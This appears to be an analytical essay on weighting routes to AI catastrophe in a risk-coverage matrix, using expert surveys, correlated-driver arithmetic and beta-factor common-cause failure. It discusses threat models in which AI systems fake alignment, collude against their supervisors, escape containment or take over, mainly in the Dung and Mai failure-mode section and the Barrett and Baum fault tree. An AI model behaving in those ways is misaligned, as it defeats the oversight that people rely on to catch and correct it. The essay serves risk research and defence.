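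These ratios don't measure how well the public is protected. The documents include failed bills, leave out general laws, and are all American, while the experts were considering the whole world. The figure for misalignment also leaves out the hundreds of people working on it at companies and research groups. A planner who divided the number of people working on each route by its probability might find that misalignment was one of the better-covered rows.

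Like the sector gaps, the ratios rest on the assumption that the number of documents should be proportional to risk. The ratio for competitive dynamics is especially hard to interpret because a race is a condition rather than an outcome, so the harm the experts had in mind presumably also belongs in other rows.

The weights also have to match the rows. The MIT definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so 18% is not the probability of a coup. For a row on seizure of power, a planner might look instead at Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked a panel of AI experts about democracies becoming authoritarian. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That figure isn't the probability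 of an AI-enabled coup either, because democracies can fail for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### How the harm threshold changes the order

The Delphi study's threshold is far below human extinction. A loss of $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Losses at that rate would pass the threshold in five more years, although AI is responsible for only part of them.

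Risks that mainly cost money can also qualify as catastrophic more easily than risks that mainly kill people. The threshold treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equivalent, which values each life at $100,000, while American regulators commonly use figures above $10 million. By that standard, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues recognise that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

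Forecasts with a stricter threshold are much lower. In May and June 2026, the panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI advances slowly and 1% if it advances rapidly. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 20 times the higher estimate and 270 times the lower one. Saeri and colleagues cite similar results from earlier forecasts, which used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and gave 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

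The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The same forecasting panel also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, with about a quarter of that chance falling by 2031, or roughly 16%. The 2031 estimate covers every kind of AI-driven event and requires far fewer deaths, yet it is below the Delphi figure for five of the six risks in the table. Although the Delphi study also counted harms to things like privacy and democracy, its panel was evidently more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts were specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

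A stricter threshold will reduce some rows by a much larger factor than others, which could change their order. The forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An engineered pandemic might kill 800 million people. It is hard to see how a failed power grid would, though it could easily cost $100 billion.

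The next table illustrates the effect. Its third column contains invented figures for the share of each risk's catastrophes that would also kill more than 10% of humanity. Together, these figures imply a total risk of about 0.6%, within the forecasters' range of 0.08% to 1%.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030 | Share that kills over 10% of people | Resulting probability | Mentions per hundredth of a point |
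|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 17% | 2% | 0.34% | 1.1 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 1% | 0.21% | 5.3 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 0.1% | 0.018% | 11.7 |
| False information | 12.8% | 0.05% | 0.0064% | 142 |

Power centralisation drops from the most neglected of these four risks to the third most neglected, because a dictatorship can last a very long time without killing a tenth of humanity. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is about as bad as extinction would put it back near the top. Better forecasts can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how bad the outcomes are.

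The weights also depend on the time limit. In the slow scenario, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people rises from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100, a factor of 25. Five-year weights are low for routes that take decades, such as a gradual loss of control. Probabilities that stop in 2030 are of limited use to a funder whose research programme won't produce results until 2032.

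Raising the severity threshold makes the weights less certain as well as smaller. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The specialists' forecasts implied an annual risk of death 18 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and a risk of extinction 143 times as high.

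### Surveys of existential scenarios

The Delphi study gives a probability for each risk but uses a low severity threshold. Surveys about extinction use a high threshold but usually ask only for a total probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to one such question, in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, was a 5% probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A coverage matrix needs that total divided among routes. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey raised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

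An earlier survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), did ask about mechanisms. It was sent to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

The median answers for the five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. A commenter on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* pointed out that individual researchers had strong and conflicting opinions, so the similar medians are not good evidence for giving every row the same weight. If half the experts give one scenario 80% and another 20%, and the other half do the reverse, both scenarios average 50%, although nobody believes they are equally likely.

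"Other" had the highest median, at 20%. The researchers thought a catastrophe outside the list was more likely than any single one on it, so an "other" row needs a weight too. A planner who used the medians would also need to rescale them, since they add up to less than 100%.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the researchers answered it before ChatGPT existed. No newer survey seems to have asked researchers to divide existential risk among routes in the same way. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field how AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, but it used interviews, which are better for learning people's reasons than for producing weights. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the total risk into four component probabilities that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet asked experts to estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential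 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts to name common misconceptions about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI instead of slow harms to society, so experts still disagreed about the routes themselves.

The newest attempt, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), gave language models the question from the 2023 survey and also defined separate sources of risk for them, including malicious use and rogue AI. Planners should be careful with the answers, because models learn from what people have written, including published estimates of this kind. Agreement among a dozen models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a dozen independent experts.

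### Testing whether a gap survives

Because the weights are so uncertain, a planner needs to know which gaps would remain if the weights were wrong. The planner can test this by recalculating each ratio with the lowest and highest weights that informed people would defend, and keeping only the gaps that appear in every case.

An error that affects every row equally does not change the ranking. If the Delphi panel overstated every probability by a factor of ten, all the ratios should be ten times as high, and the order would be the same. Errors that differ between rows can change the ranking. They are likely here because different experts rated different risks, and specialists in one field may be more pessimistic than specialists in another. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm.

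The table below shows how the mentions per percentage point change under two ranges of weights. The third column uses the ends of the Delphi intervals. The study's main results give no interval for misalignment, so the table uses an assumed interval of 10% to 25%. The last column allows for every weight being three times too high or too low.

| Risk | Mentions per point | Within the interval | With threefold errors |
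|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 1.2 | 0.8–1.7 | 0.4–3.5 |
| Misalignment | 2.2 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.7–6.7 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5.3 | 4.1–7.4 | 1.8–16 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 5.7 | 4.7–7.3 | 1.9–17 |
| False information | 7.1 | 5.0–10.2 | 2.4–21 |
| Competitive dynamics | 15.1 | 11.6–20.9 | 5.0–45 |

For any values within the intervals, power centralisation and misalignment rank below the other four risks, and competitive dynamics ranks above the other five. The intervals for the three middle risks overlap, so their order is not meaningful. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three, only the ranking of competitive dynamics above power centralisation holds.

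The wider test is probably closer to the range of opinion, because the intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, which can be fairly stable even when its members disagree widely. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts about AI, and individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

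Even the choice of average can change a weight. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) combined three forecasts for each of several possible precursors of existential risk. The forecasts were 10%, 2% and 0.8% for unintentional biological or chemical harm, and 2%, 2% and 2.5% for biological weapons. Both medians are 2%, but the arithmetic mean makes the first hazard about twice as likely as the second. Samotsvety used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three forecasts' product, and got 2.6% and 2.2%.

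A single forecast of zero makes a geometric mean zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Without adjustment, any one of those forecasts could have given the route zero weight in the table.

Another check is to calculate how low a route's probability would have to be to close its gap. Misalignment would match the 5.3 mentions per point for weapons and cyberattacks if its probability were about 7% instead of 17%. Power centralisation would match it at about 4% instead of 18%. Someone who thinks a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 is unlikely could reasonably believe 7%, so people can disagree about whether that gap exists. The gap for power centralisation would remain even if the probability estimate were off by more.

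Power centralisation also looks neglected under entirely different weights. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% chose power centralisation, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Dividing each risk's mentions by its percentage gives 0.9, 4.2 and 5.7 respectively. But the gap for power centralisation is poorly supported when only deaths count, whereas misalignment looked even more neglected under the stricter threshold. Since no gap passes every test, it is more useful to record which assumption each one depends on than to keep only those that pass them all.

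Some people would object to using weights at all. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is "no scientific way" to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Dividing a count of documents by a guess gives a precise-looking number that readers may mistake for a measurement. The most quoted result of MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has this problem. The paper leads with the finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and says that most established frameworks would treat such a risk as intolerable. But it describes 10% as only a reference level, and warns that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it.

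The objection is a good reason to distrust small differences, but it doesn't justify going back to counting marks. An unweighted count still assigns equal weights, which few of the experts in any of these surveys would defend. A planner can avoid most of the false precision by publishing broad bands instead of exact ratios. Based on mentions, power centralisation and misalignment would go in the lowest band, competitive dynamics in the highest, and the other three in between. Using bands would discourage planners from moving money because one risk scored 5.3 and another 5.7.

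## When routes share causes

Even with good route weights, a planner can't tell how much risk closing one route would remove without knowing how the routes overlap.

Suppose there are five routes, each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an intervention closes one of them completely. The total risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

| How the routes are related | Total risk | After closing one | Fall |
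|---|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| They are independent | 41.0% | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| They occur in exactly the same circumstances | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If there are five routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% probability, the benefit of closing one depends on how the routes are related. If they are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add, so closing one lowers the total risk from 50% to 40%. If they are independent, the total falls from about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) to about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If whatever sets off one route also sets off the others, the total stays at 10%, because the other four routes are still open.

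Closing a route prevents a catastrophe only when no other route would have caused one anyway. For independent routes, the chance that only the closed route would have caused a catastrophe is 10% × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%, which matches the fall in the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly says, without giving numbers, that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that claims about overall risk also require examining alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

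This measure treats five catastrophes as no worse than one. That makes sense for human extinction, which can happen only once. It makes less sense for disasters that each kill a million people, because preventing one would save a million lives even if another still happened. When harms add up like this, closing a route removes the same expected harm regardless of how the routes overlap.

### Combining published probabilities

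If the 18 risks that the MIT Delphi experts rated at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall chance from their results. They did not ask the experts for a joint probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. If every other catastrophe happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the overall chance would be 21.5%, the same as for that risk alone.

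More detailed models also commonly assume independence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concluded that this assumption is "rarely justified", partly because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so several steps of an attack become easier at once.

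Routes can also depend on the same prediction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes several catastrophic risks from AI as independent, but notes in a footnote the possible objection that they all assume large increases in AI capability. If progress stalled, most of these routes would become less likely.

### A race between developers

A shared driver is a condition that makes several routes more likely, and the usual example is a race between AI developers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing increases catastrophic risks because developers put being first ahead of reducing those risks.

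Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a race. Each of the five routes has an 18% chance of ending in catastrophe if there is a race and a 2% chance if there isn't, and nothing else connects them. Each route's overall probability is still 10%, the average of the two, so the route weights are the same as before. The total risk is different:

| Situation | Risk with a race | Risk without a race | Total risk |
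|---|---|---|---|
| Five routes, 50% chance of a race | 1 − 0.82⁵ = 62.9% | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% | 36.3% |
| One route closed, 50% chance of a race | 1 − 0.82⁴ = 54.8% | 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% | 31.3% |
| Five routes, 40% chance of a race | 62.9% | 9.6% | 30.9% |

In the top two rows, the total is the average of the risks with and without a race, because both situations are equally likely. In the bottom row, it is 0.4 × 62.9% + 0.6 × 9.6%.

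Cutting the chance of a race by ten percentage points lowers the total risk slightly more than eliminating one route. Eliminating a route lowers the total by only 5.0 points, compared with 6.6 when the routes were independent, because catastrophes now cluster in the cases where there is a race. In those cases, another route often leads to catastrophe anyway.

Work on a driver is worth most when it affects many open routes, so how it compares with closing one route depends on how many are open. With four open instead of five, closing one would lower the total risk by 5.9 points, while the same cut in the chance of a race would lower it by 4.7. With only one open, closing it would lower the risk by 10 points, and the cut would lower it by 1.6.

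### Where the marks go

Suppose developers could cut the chance of a race to 40% by agreeing on minimum safety standards. This agreement is hard to record in a coverage matrix. If a planner marked only measures aimed at a particular route, the agreement's column would be blank. A planner who marked anything that would help could fill every row, but each mark would be weak, because the agreement lowers each route's probability only from 10% to 8.4%.

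Adding up an intervention's effects across rows can also give the wrong answer. The agreement takes 1.6 points off each of five routes, for a total of 8, while closing one route takes 10 points off that route alone. Closing the route has the larger total, but the agreement does more to reduce the chance of any catastrophe. The sum is the right measure only if the harms add up, as they would for separate disasters with a million deaths each.

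The weak marks would also make every row look better defended, even though all of them depend on the same agreement.

### Counting a race as a route

Most of the harm from a race between developers comes from the unsafe systems they release, so it already belongs in other rows. Giving the race its own row, as the MIT taxonomy does with "competitive dynamics", might seem simpler, but that row would cover mostly the same harm.

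In the worked example, the chance that a race and a catastrophe both happen is 50% × 62.9%, or 31.5%. A sixth row for this combination would be the largest in the table, although every catastrophe in it is already counted in one of the other five rows. A planner who treated all six rows as independent would calculate a total risk of 59.5% instead of 36.3%.

Comments from the Delphi experts suggest that some did count harms this way. One raised the scores for competitive dynamics after deciding that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", for instance because developers had cut corners on safety. Another put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% and called such failure "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing and unsafe deployment.

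The survey asked about each risk separately, so the experts were not necessarily making a mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of the risks overlap or interact, although the taxonomy gave them distinct labels. They say that an AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could plausibly fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

A row for a driver can also suggest a gap that isn't there. Saeri and colleagues studied 200 large companies and found that almost none publicly acknowledged competitive dynamics. But weapons and cyberattacks, which a race could make more likely, were among the five risks that companies acknowledged most often. The nearly empty row is evidence that companies don't talk about racing, which few would want to admit to, but it is much weaker evidence that they are ignoring the catastrophes a race could cause.

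### Separating drivers from routes

If the main matrix lists only outcomes, drivers need a second table. For the three routes in the original example, it might begin like this:

| Driver | AI-assisted pandemic | Takeover by a misaligned system | Seizure of power by a small group | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between developers | More likely, because developers test less before release | More likely, because there is less time for alignment research | Unclear | Shared safety standards |
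| Governments overloaded by other crises | More harmful, because the response is slower | More likely, because officials may miss the warning signs | More likely, because institutions are weaker | Spare staff and funds for emergencies |

It is unclear whether the race makes seizures of power more or less likely. Haste could weaken the checks on who controls a lab's models, but rival developers can stop any one of them from becoming dominant. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post, cites concentration of power as a reason for concern about interventions that reduce competition between AI providers.

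This side effect could cancel the whole benefit. Suppose one of the five routes in the worked example is a seizure of power, and a merger of rival labs cuts the chance of a race from 50% to 40%. If the merger also made a seizure of power about 7 percentage points more likely, with or without a race, the total risk would stay at roughly 36%.

A second table shows which routes a driver affects but not where in each route it acts. A causal diagram can show both. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) is a useful example. It uses a fault tree, which starts with the catastrophe at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate requires all the events directly below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one.

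Their tree covers a single route, in which an AI system improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and then causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- Such a superintelligence is possible.
- People build the system that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail.
- The system does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

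Each of the middle conditions branches further. For example, containment can fail because the developers never tried it or because the system escaped.

Barrett and Baum draw interventions as separate boxes, with arrows to the events they could influence. One is a review board that can stop risky research projects or direct money away from them. It has an arrow to each way of building the initial system, and another to developers creating a superintelligence without containment. The arrows are separate because the board may influence some events more than others. It might have more influence over AI partly modelled on the human brain, which could require a large dedicated project, than over AI that emerges from existing networks.

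A planner could draw a race in the same way, with arrows to "no attempt at safe goals" and "no containment". The race would then appear only once, however many branches it affected. The planner would calculate the tree's risk with and without a race, then average the two results, weighted by the chance of each case, as in the worked example.

Barrett and Baum also mark places where they don't know how the events combine. They list four types of safety measure that developers could build in before the system starts improving itself, but it is unclear whether one would be enough or all four are necessary, so they label this gate "AND/OR?". If each measure independently fails half the time, the overall chance of failure is about 6% (0.5⁴) when any one is enough and about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴) when all four have to work.

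The diagram gives no probabilities for the events, and its arrows from interventions are meant as illustrations. So it helps in deciding how to draw a route, but it can't show which intervention is best.

Planners who want numbers can use a Bayesian network, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as a graphical model of the probabilistic relationships among a set of variables. The race example is a very small network that needs 11 probabilities: one for the race and two for each of the five routes. With a second driver, each route needs a probability for every combination of the two drivers, and the total rises to 22. With five drivers, the total is 165, even if the drivers are independent.

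Few of those probabilities would have much evidence behind them. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the connections between variables can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. Standard Bayesian networks also can't directly represent feedback loops, such as a race that causes an accident, which frightens developers into slowing down. Two or three drivers are probably enough for most coverage matrices.

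### Harms that make each other worse

Routes can also affect one another directly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a future in which AI causes several harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, that do much more damage together than they would separately. The combined damage leads to an existential catastrophe or amounts to one.

Bales's main explanation is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaker governments. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in the British health system. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, which gives them less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

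One possible result is a takeover that a healthier society would have prevented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system attempts a takeover, and that an attempt would succeed 20% of the time in a well-functioning society but 60% of the time in one already in crisis. The crisis then raises the risk of a successful takeover from 2% to 6%. Bales also describes two catastrophes that don't require a takeover attempt: an extreme and lasting concentration of power, and a gradual transfer of decisions to competing AI systems that nobody can control.

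This creates a problem for matrices with a high harm threshold. Unemployment and disinformation may never kill millions of people on their own, so a planner might reasonably leave them out of the rows. If Bales is right, they still belong in the list of drivers, because they could make several of the remaining routes more likely. Bales tentatively suggests focusing on the concentration of power and on anything that undermines society's capacity to deal with challenges.

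Bales argues only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on cases where things go badly. But harms can also reduce one another, as when a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation that might prevent other harms. A planner who recorded only the interactions that make harms worse would overestimate the total risk.

### The case against favouring drivers

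The worked example assumes that someone can cut the chance of a race by ten points, which may be much harder than blocking one route. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefits go to society as a whole. If an agreement cut the chance of a race by only five points, the total risk would fall by 2.7 points, about half as much as it would from blocking a route.

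The assumption that a defence closes a route completely is also generous. A defence that halved the probability of one route, whether or not there was a race, would lower the total by 2.5 points, slightly less than the weaker agreement would.

Experts disagree about whether races are hard to slow. One participant in the Delphi study thought there were "very easy things" industry could do. For example, developers could form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum standards. The same expert was less sure what would work between countries. An agreement among American companies might do little if their main worry was a Chinese competitor.

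The effect of a driver on each route is also uncertain. It is fairly clear how screening DNA orders could stop an attacker who needs to buy DNA, but much less clear how far a race raises the chance of a pandemic. Suppose each route's probability is 14% with a race and 6% without, instead of 18% and 2%. Cutting the chance of a race from 50% to 40% would lower the total risk by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for closing one route.

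Each route still has an overall probability of 10% under these assumptions, so planners couldn't tell which assumption was right by improving the route weights. They would need evidence about the driver, such as whether developers test their models less thoroughly when a rival is about to release one.

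## When defences fail together

Just as one cause can lead to catastrophe by several routes, one condition can defeat several defences. A route with five marks in its row may therefore be little better protected than a route with one.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) calculates the risk when failures are fully independent and when they are fully correlated. Suppose safety depends on ten techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. A coverage matrix would show ten marks in both cases.

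### The beta-factor model

Real defences probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often handle such cases with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In their textbook slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries.

The model divides each component's failures into two types. An independent failure affects only one component, while a common-cause failure disables all of them at once. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

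Let *f* be the chance that a defence fails and *k* the number of defences. All *k* can fail in two ways:

- The common cause occurs, with probability β*f*, and every defence fails.
- The common cause does not occur, with probability 1 − β*f*, but every defence happens to fail independently. Each defence must still fail with probability *f* overall, so its chance of failing in this case is *r* = (1 − β)*f* ÷ (1 − β*f*). The chance that all *k* do so is *r*ᵏ.

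Together these give:

chance that all fail = β*f* + (1 − β*f*) × *r*ᵏ

Adding defences shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first, so the total can never fall below β*f*. If each defence fails 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures are shared by all the defences, the minimum is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

| Defences | Independent | A tenth of failures common to all | Perfectly correlated |
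|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0000% | 10% |

In the middle column, ten defences protect about as well as two independent ones, and nearly all the benefit comes from the first three. Reducing the overlap would help more than adding defences. If only a twentieth of the failures were common to all defences, three defences would fail together 0.59% of the time, a lower rate than any number of defences could reach with an overlap of a tenth.

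The same correction applies to the earlier example of biological misuse, where seven interventions that each failed half the time cut a 3.3% risk to 0.03%. If a tenth of their failures had a common cause, the remaining risk would be 0.18%, or seven times as high.

For industrial equipment, engineers estimate β from data, expert judgement or checklists. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for parts such as sensors, and half that for the logic units that process their signals. An older checklist gives values of up to 30% for designs that score badly on factors such as separation and similarity. These ranges are only a rough guide for AI safety, where defences are newer and much less well understood.

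The model's main simplification is to assume that a common cause defeats every defence. A shared weakness might affect only three defences out of ten, in which case the model overestimates the risk.

Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish a root cause from a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the same cause. If a technician calibrates two sensors wrongly, the root cause is the mistake and the coupling factor is that the same person calibrated both. Engineers can weaken the coupling by separating the components or using different designs. To do the same for AI, planners first need to know what the defences have in common.

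### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai looked for such commonalities among seven ways of aligning AI systems:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** replaces or supplements those people with an AI system that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor.
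- **Debate** has AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- **Scientist AI** explains the world without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process.

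They then asked which of seven conditions might make each technique fail:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's cost, which may be money or lower performance.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their supervisors.
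- **Emergent misalignment:** bad behaviour learned in one narrow area spreads to others.
- **Hard checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In their table, reproduced here with totals added, "yes" means the condition is a failure mode of the technique. Question marks stand for unclear cases and are not counted in the totals.

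| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Bad generalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| RLAIF | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Debate | ? | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
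| Representation engineering | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | – | ? | – | – | – | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |

The first three rows are similar because the techniques all fit the usual way of building language models, in which developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour. That makes them easy to adopt, so the safety tax is not a problem. It also means a model that learned to deceive during the first stage could undermine all three.

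RLHF isn't vulnerable to collusion because the feedback comes directly from people. Representation engineering works on a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to judge the model's answers. Scientist AI avoids early deception because a system arguably needs goals before it can pretend to have different ones. But Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would discourage companies from using it.

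### Measuring the overlap

A simple measure of overlap between two techniques is, of the failure modes that affect either technique, the fraction that affect both. The figures below again exclude the question marks.

| Pair | Overlap |
|---|---|
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 6 of 6 |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 of 6 |
| RLAIF and debate | 5 of 6 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 of 5 |
| Representation engineering and iterated amplification | 1 of 3 |
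| Debate and representation engineering | 1 of 6 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 of 3 |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have exactly the same failure modes, so by this measure a plan that uses one gains nothing from adding the other. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, although each has others of its own.

A planner can count the conditions that could defeat every technique in a row of a matrix. Five conditions could defeat RLHF, and all five could also defeat RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, so adding those two techniques doesn't reduce the count. Adding representation engineering reduces it to two, early deception and bad generalisation. Adding debate as well leaves only bad generalisation, and adding Scientist AI leaves none.

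This count doesn't account for two conditions occurring together. Early deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats debate, so a plan that used both techniques could fail even though they share no failure mode. That combination is quite plausible, since systems that hide their goals from people might also be willing to cooperate with each other against them.

### What Dung and Mai conclude, and how well it holds up

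Dung and Mai draw four main conclusions from the table:

- Relying only on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is very risky, because they share so many failure modes.
- Scientist AI and iterated amplification look promising because they have the fewest failure modes, but their cost may put private companies off. Publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them.
- Debate and representation engineering together would prevent almost all the failure modes, if developers can make them work together.
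- Bad generalisation is one of the most pressing research problems, because it threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

They also argue that a technique with unusual failure modes often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the other techniques.

However, some of the cells conflict with Dung and Mai's own explanations. The conflicts appear in their October 2025 preprint and remain in the version published in July 2026.

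The most serious conflict between the table and its explanation is over iterated amplification. Dung and Mai mark it as safe from early deception and collusion in the table, but write in the explanation that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Elsewhere, they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception. The table is therefore probably wrong about deception and may also be wrong about collusion.

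For Scientist AI, the table has a question mark under capability jumps, but the explanation lists them as a failure mode. A very capable system might develop goals after all, or people might misuse it.

The summary of debate and representation engineering also omits two weaknesses that the table includes, capability jumps for debate and bad generalisation for representation engineering. It describes the cost of representation engineering as moderate, but the table and the explanation treat it as low.

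The conclusion about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation still holds, because none of the disputed cells are in their rows. The conclusion about bad generalisation also holds.

The conclusion about which techniques have the fewest failure modes holds only in part. If the explanations are right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and Scientist AI has two instead of one. Scientist AI would then tie with representation engineering, which should have been on the list already because it had two failure modes in the published table, the same as iterated amplification.

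Debate and representation engineering still share only one of the six failure modes, but it is bad generalisation, which Dung and Mai consider very pressing. The summary omits this overlap, which makes the pair look safer than it is. Representation engineering and Scientist AI look like a better match, because they share no failure modes even after the corrections. But nobody has shown that Scientist AI can work with today's training methods, and Dung and Mai think finding out would take substantial research.

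Dung and Mai describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". It covers only methods that try to make a system aligned, and leaves out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm a misaligned system can do. Those measures may well fail in different conditions.

### Why shared failure modes are not correlations

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The table doesn't show whether that chance is 2% or 90%, or how likely the condition is to occur.

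Suppose each of the six conditions that threaten both RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation has a 0.5% chance of occurring, independently of the others. The chance that at least one occurs is then about 3%. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, but if it had a 20% chance of occurring, they would face a shared threat almost seven times as often as the first pair.

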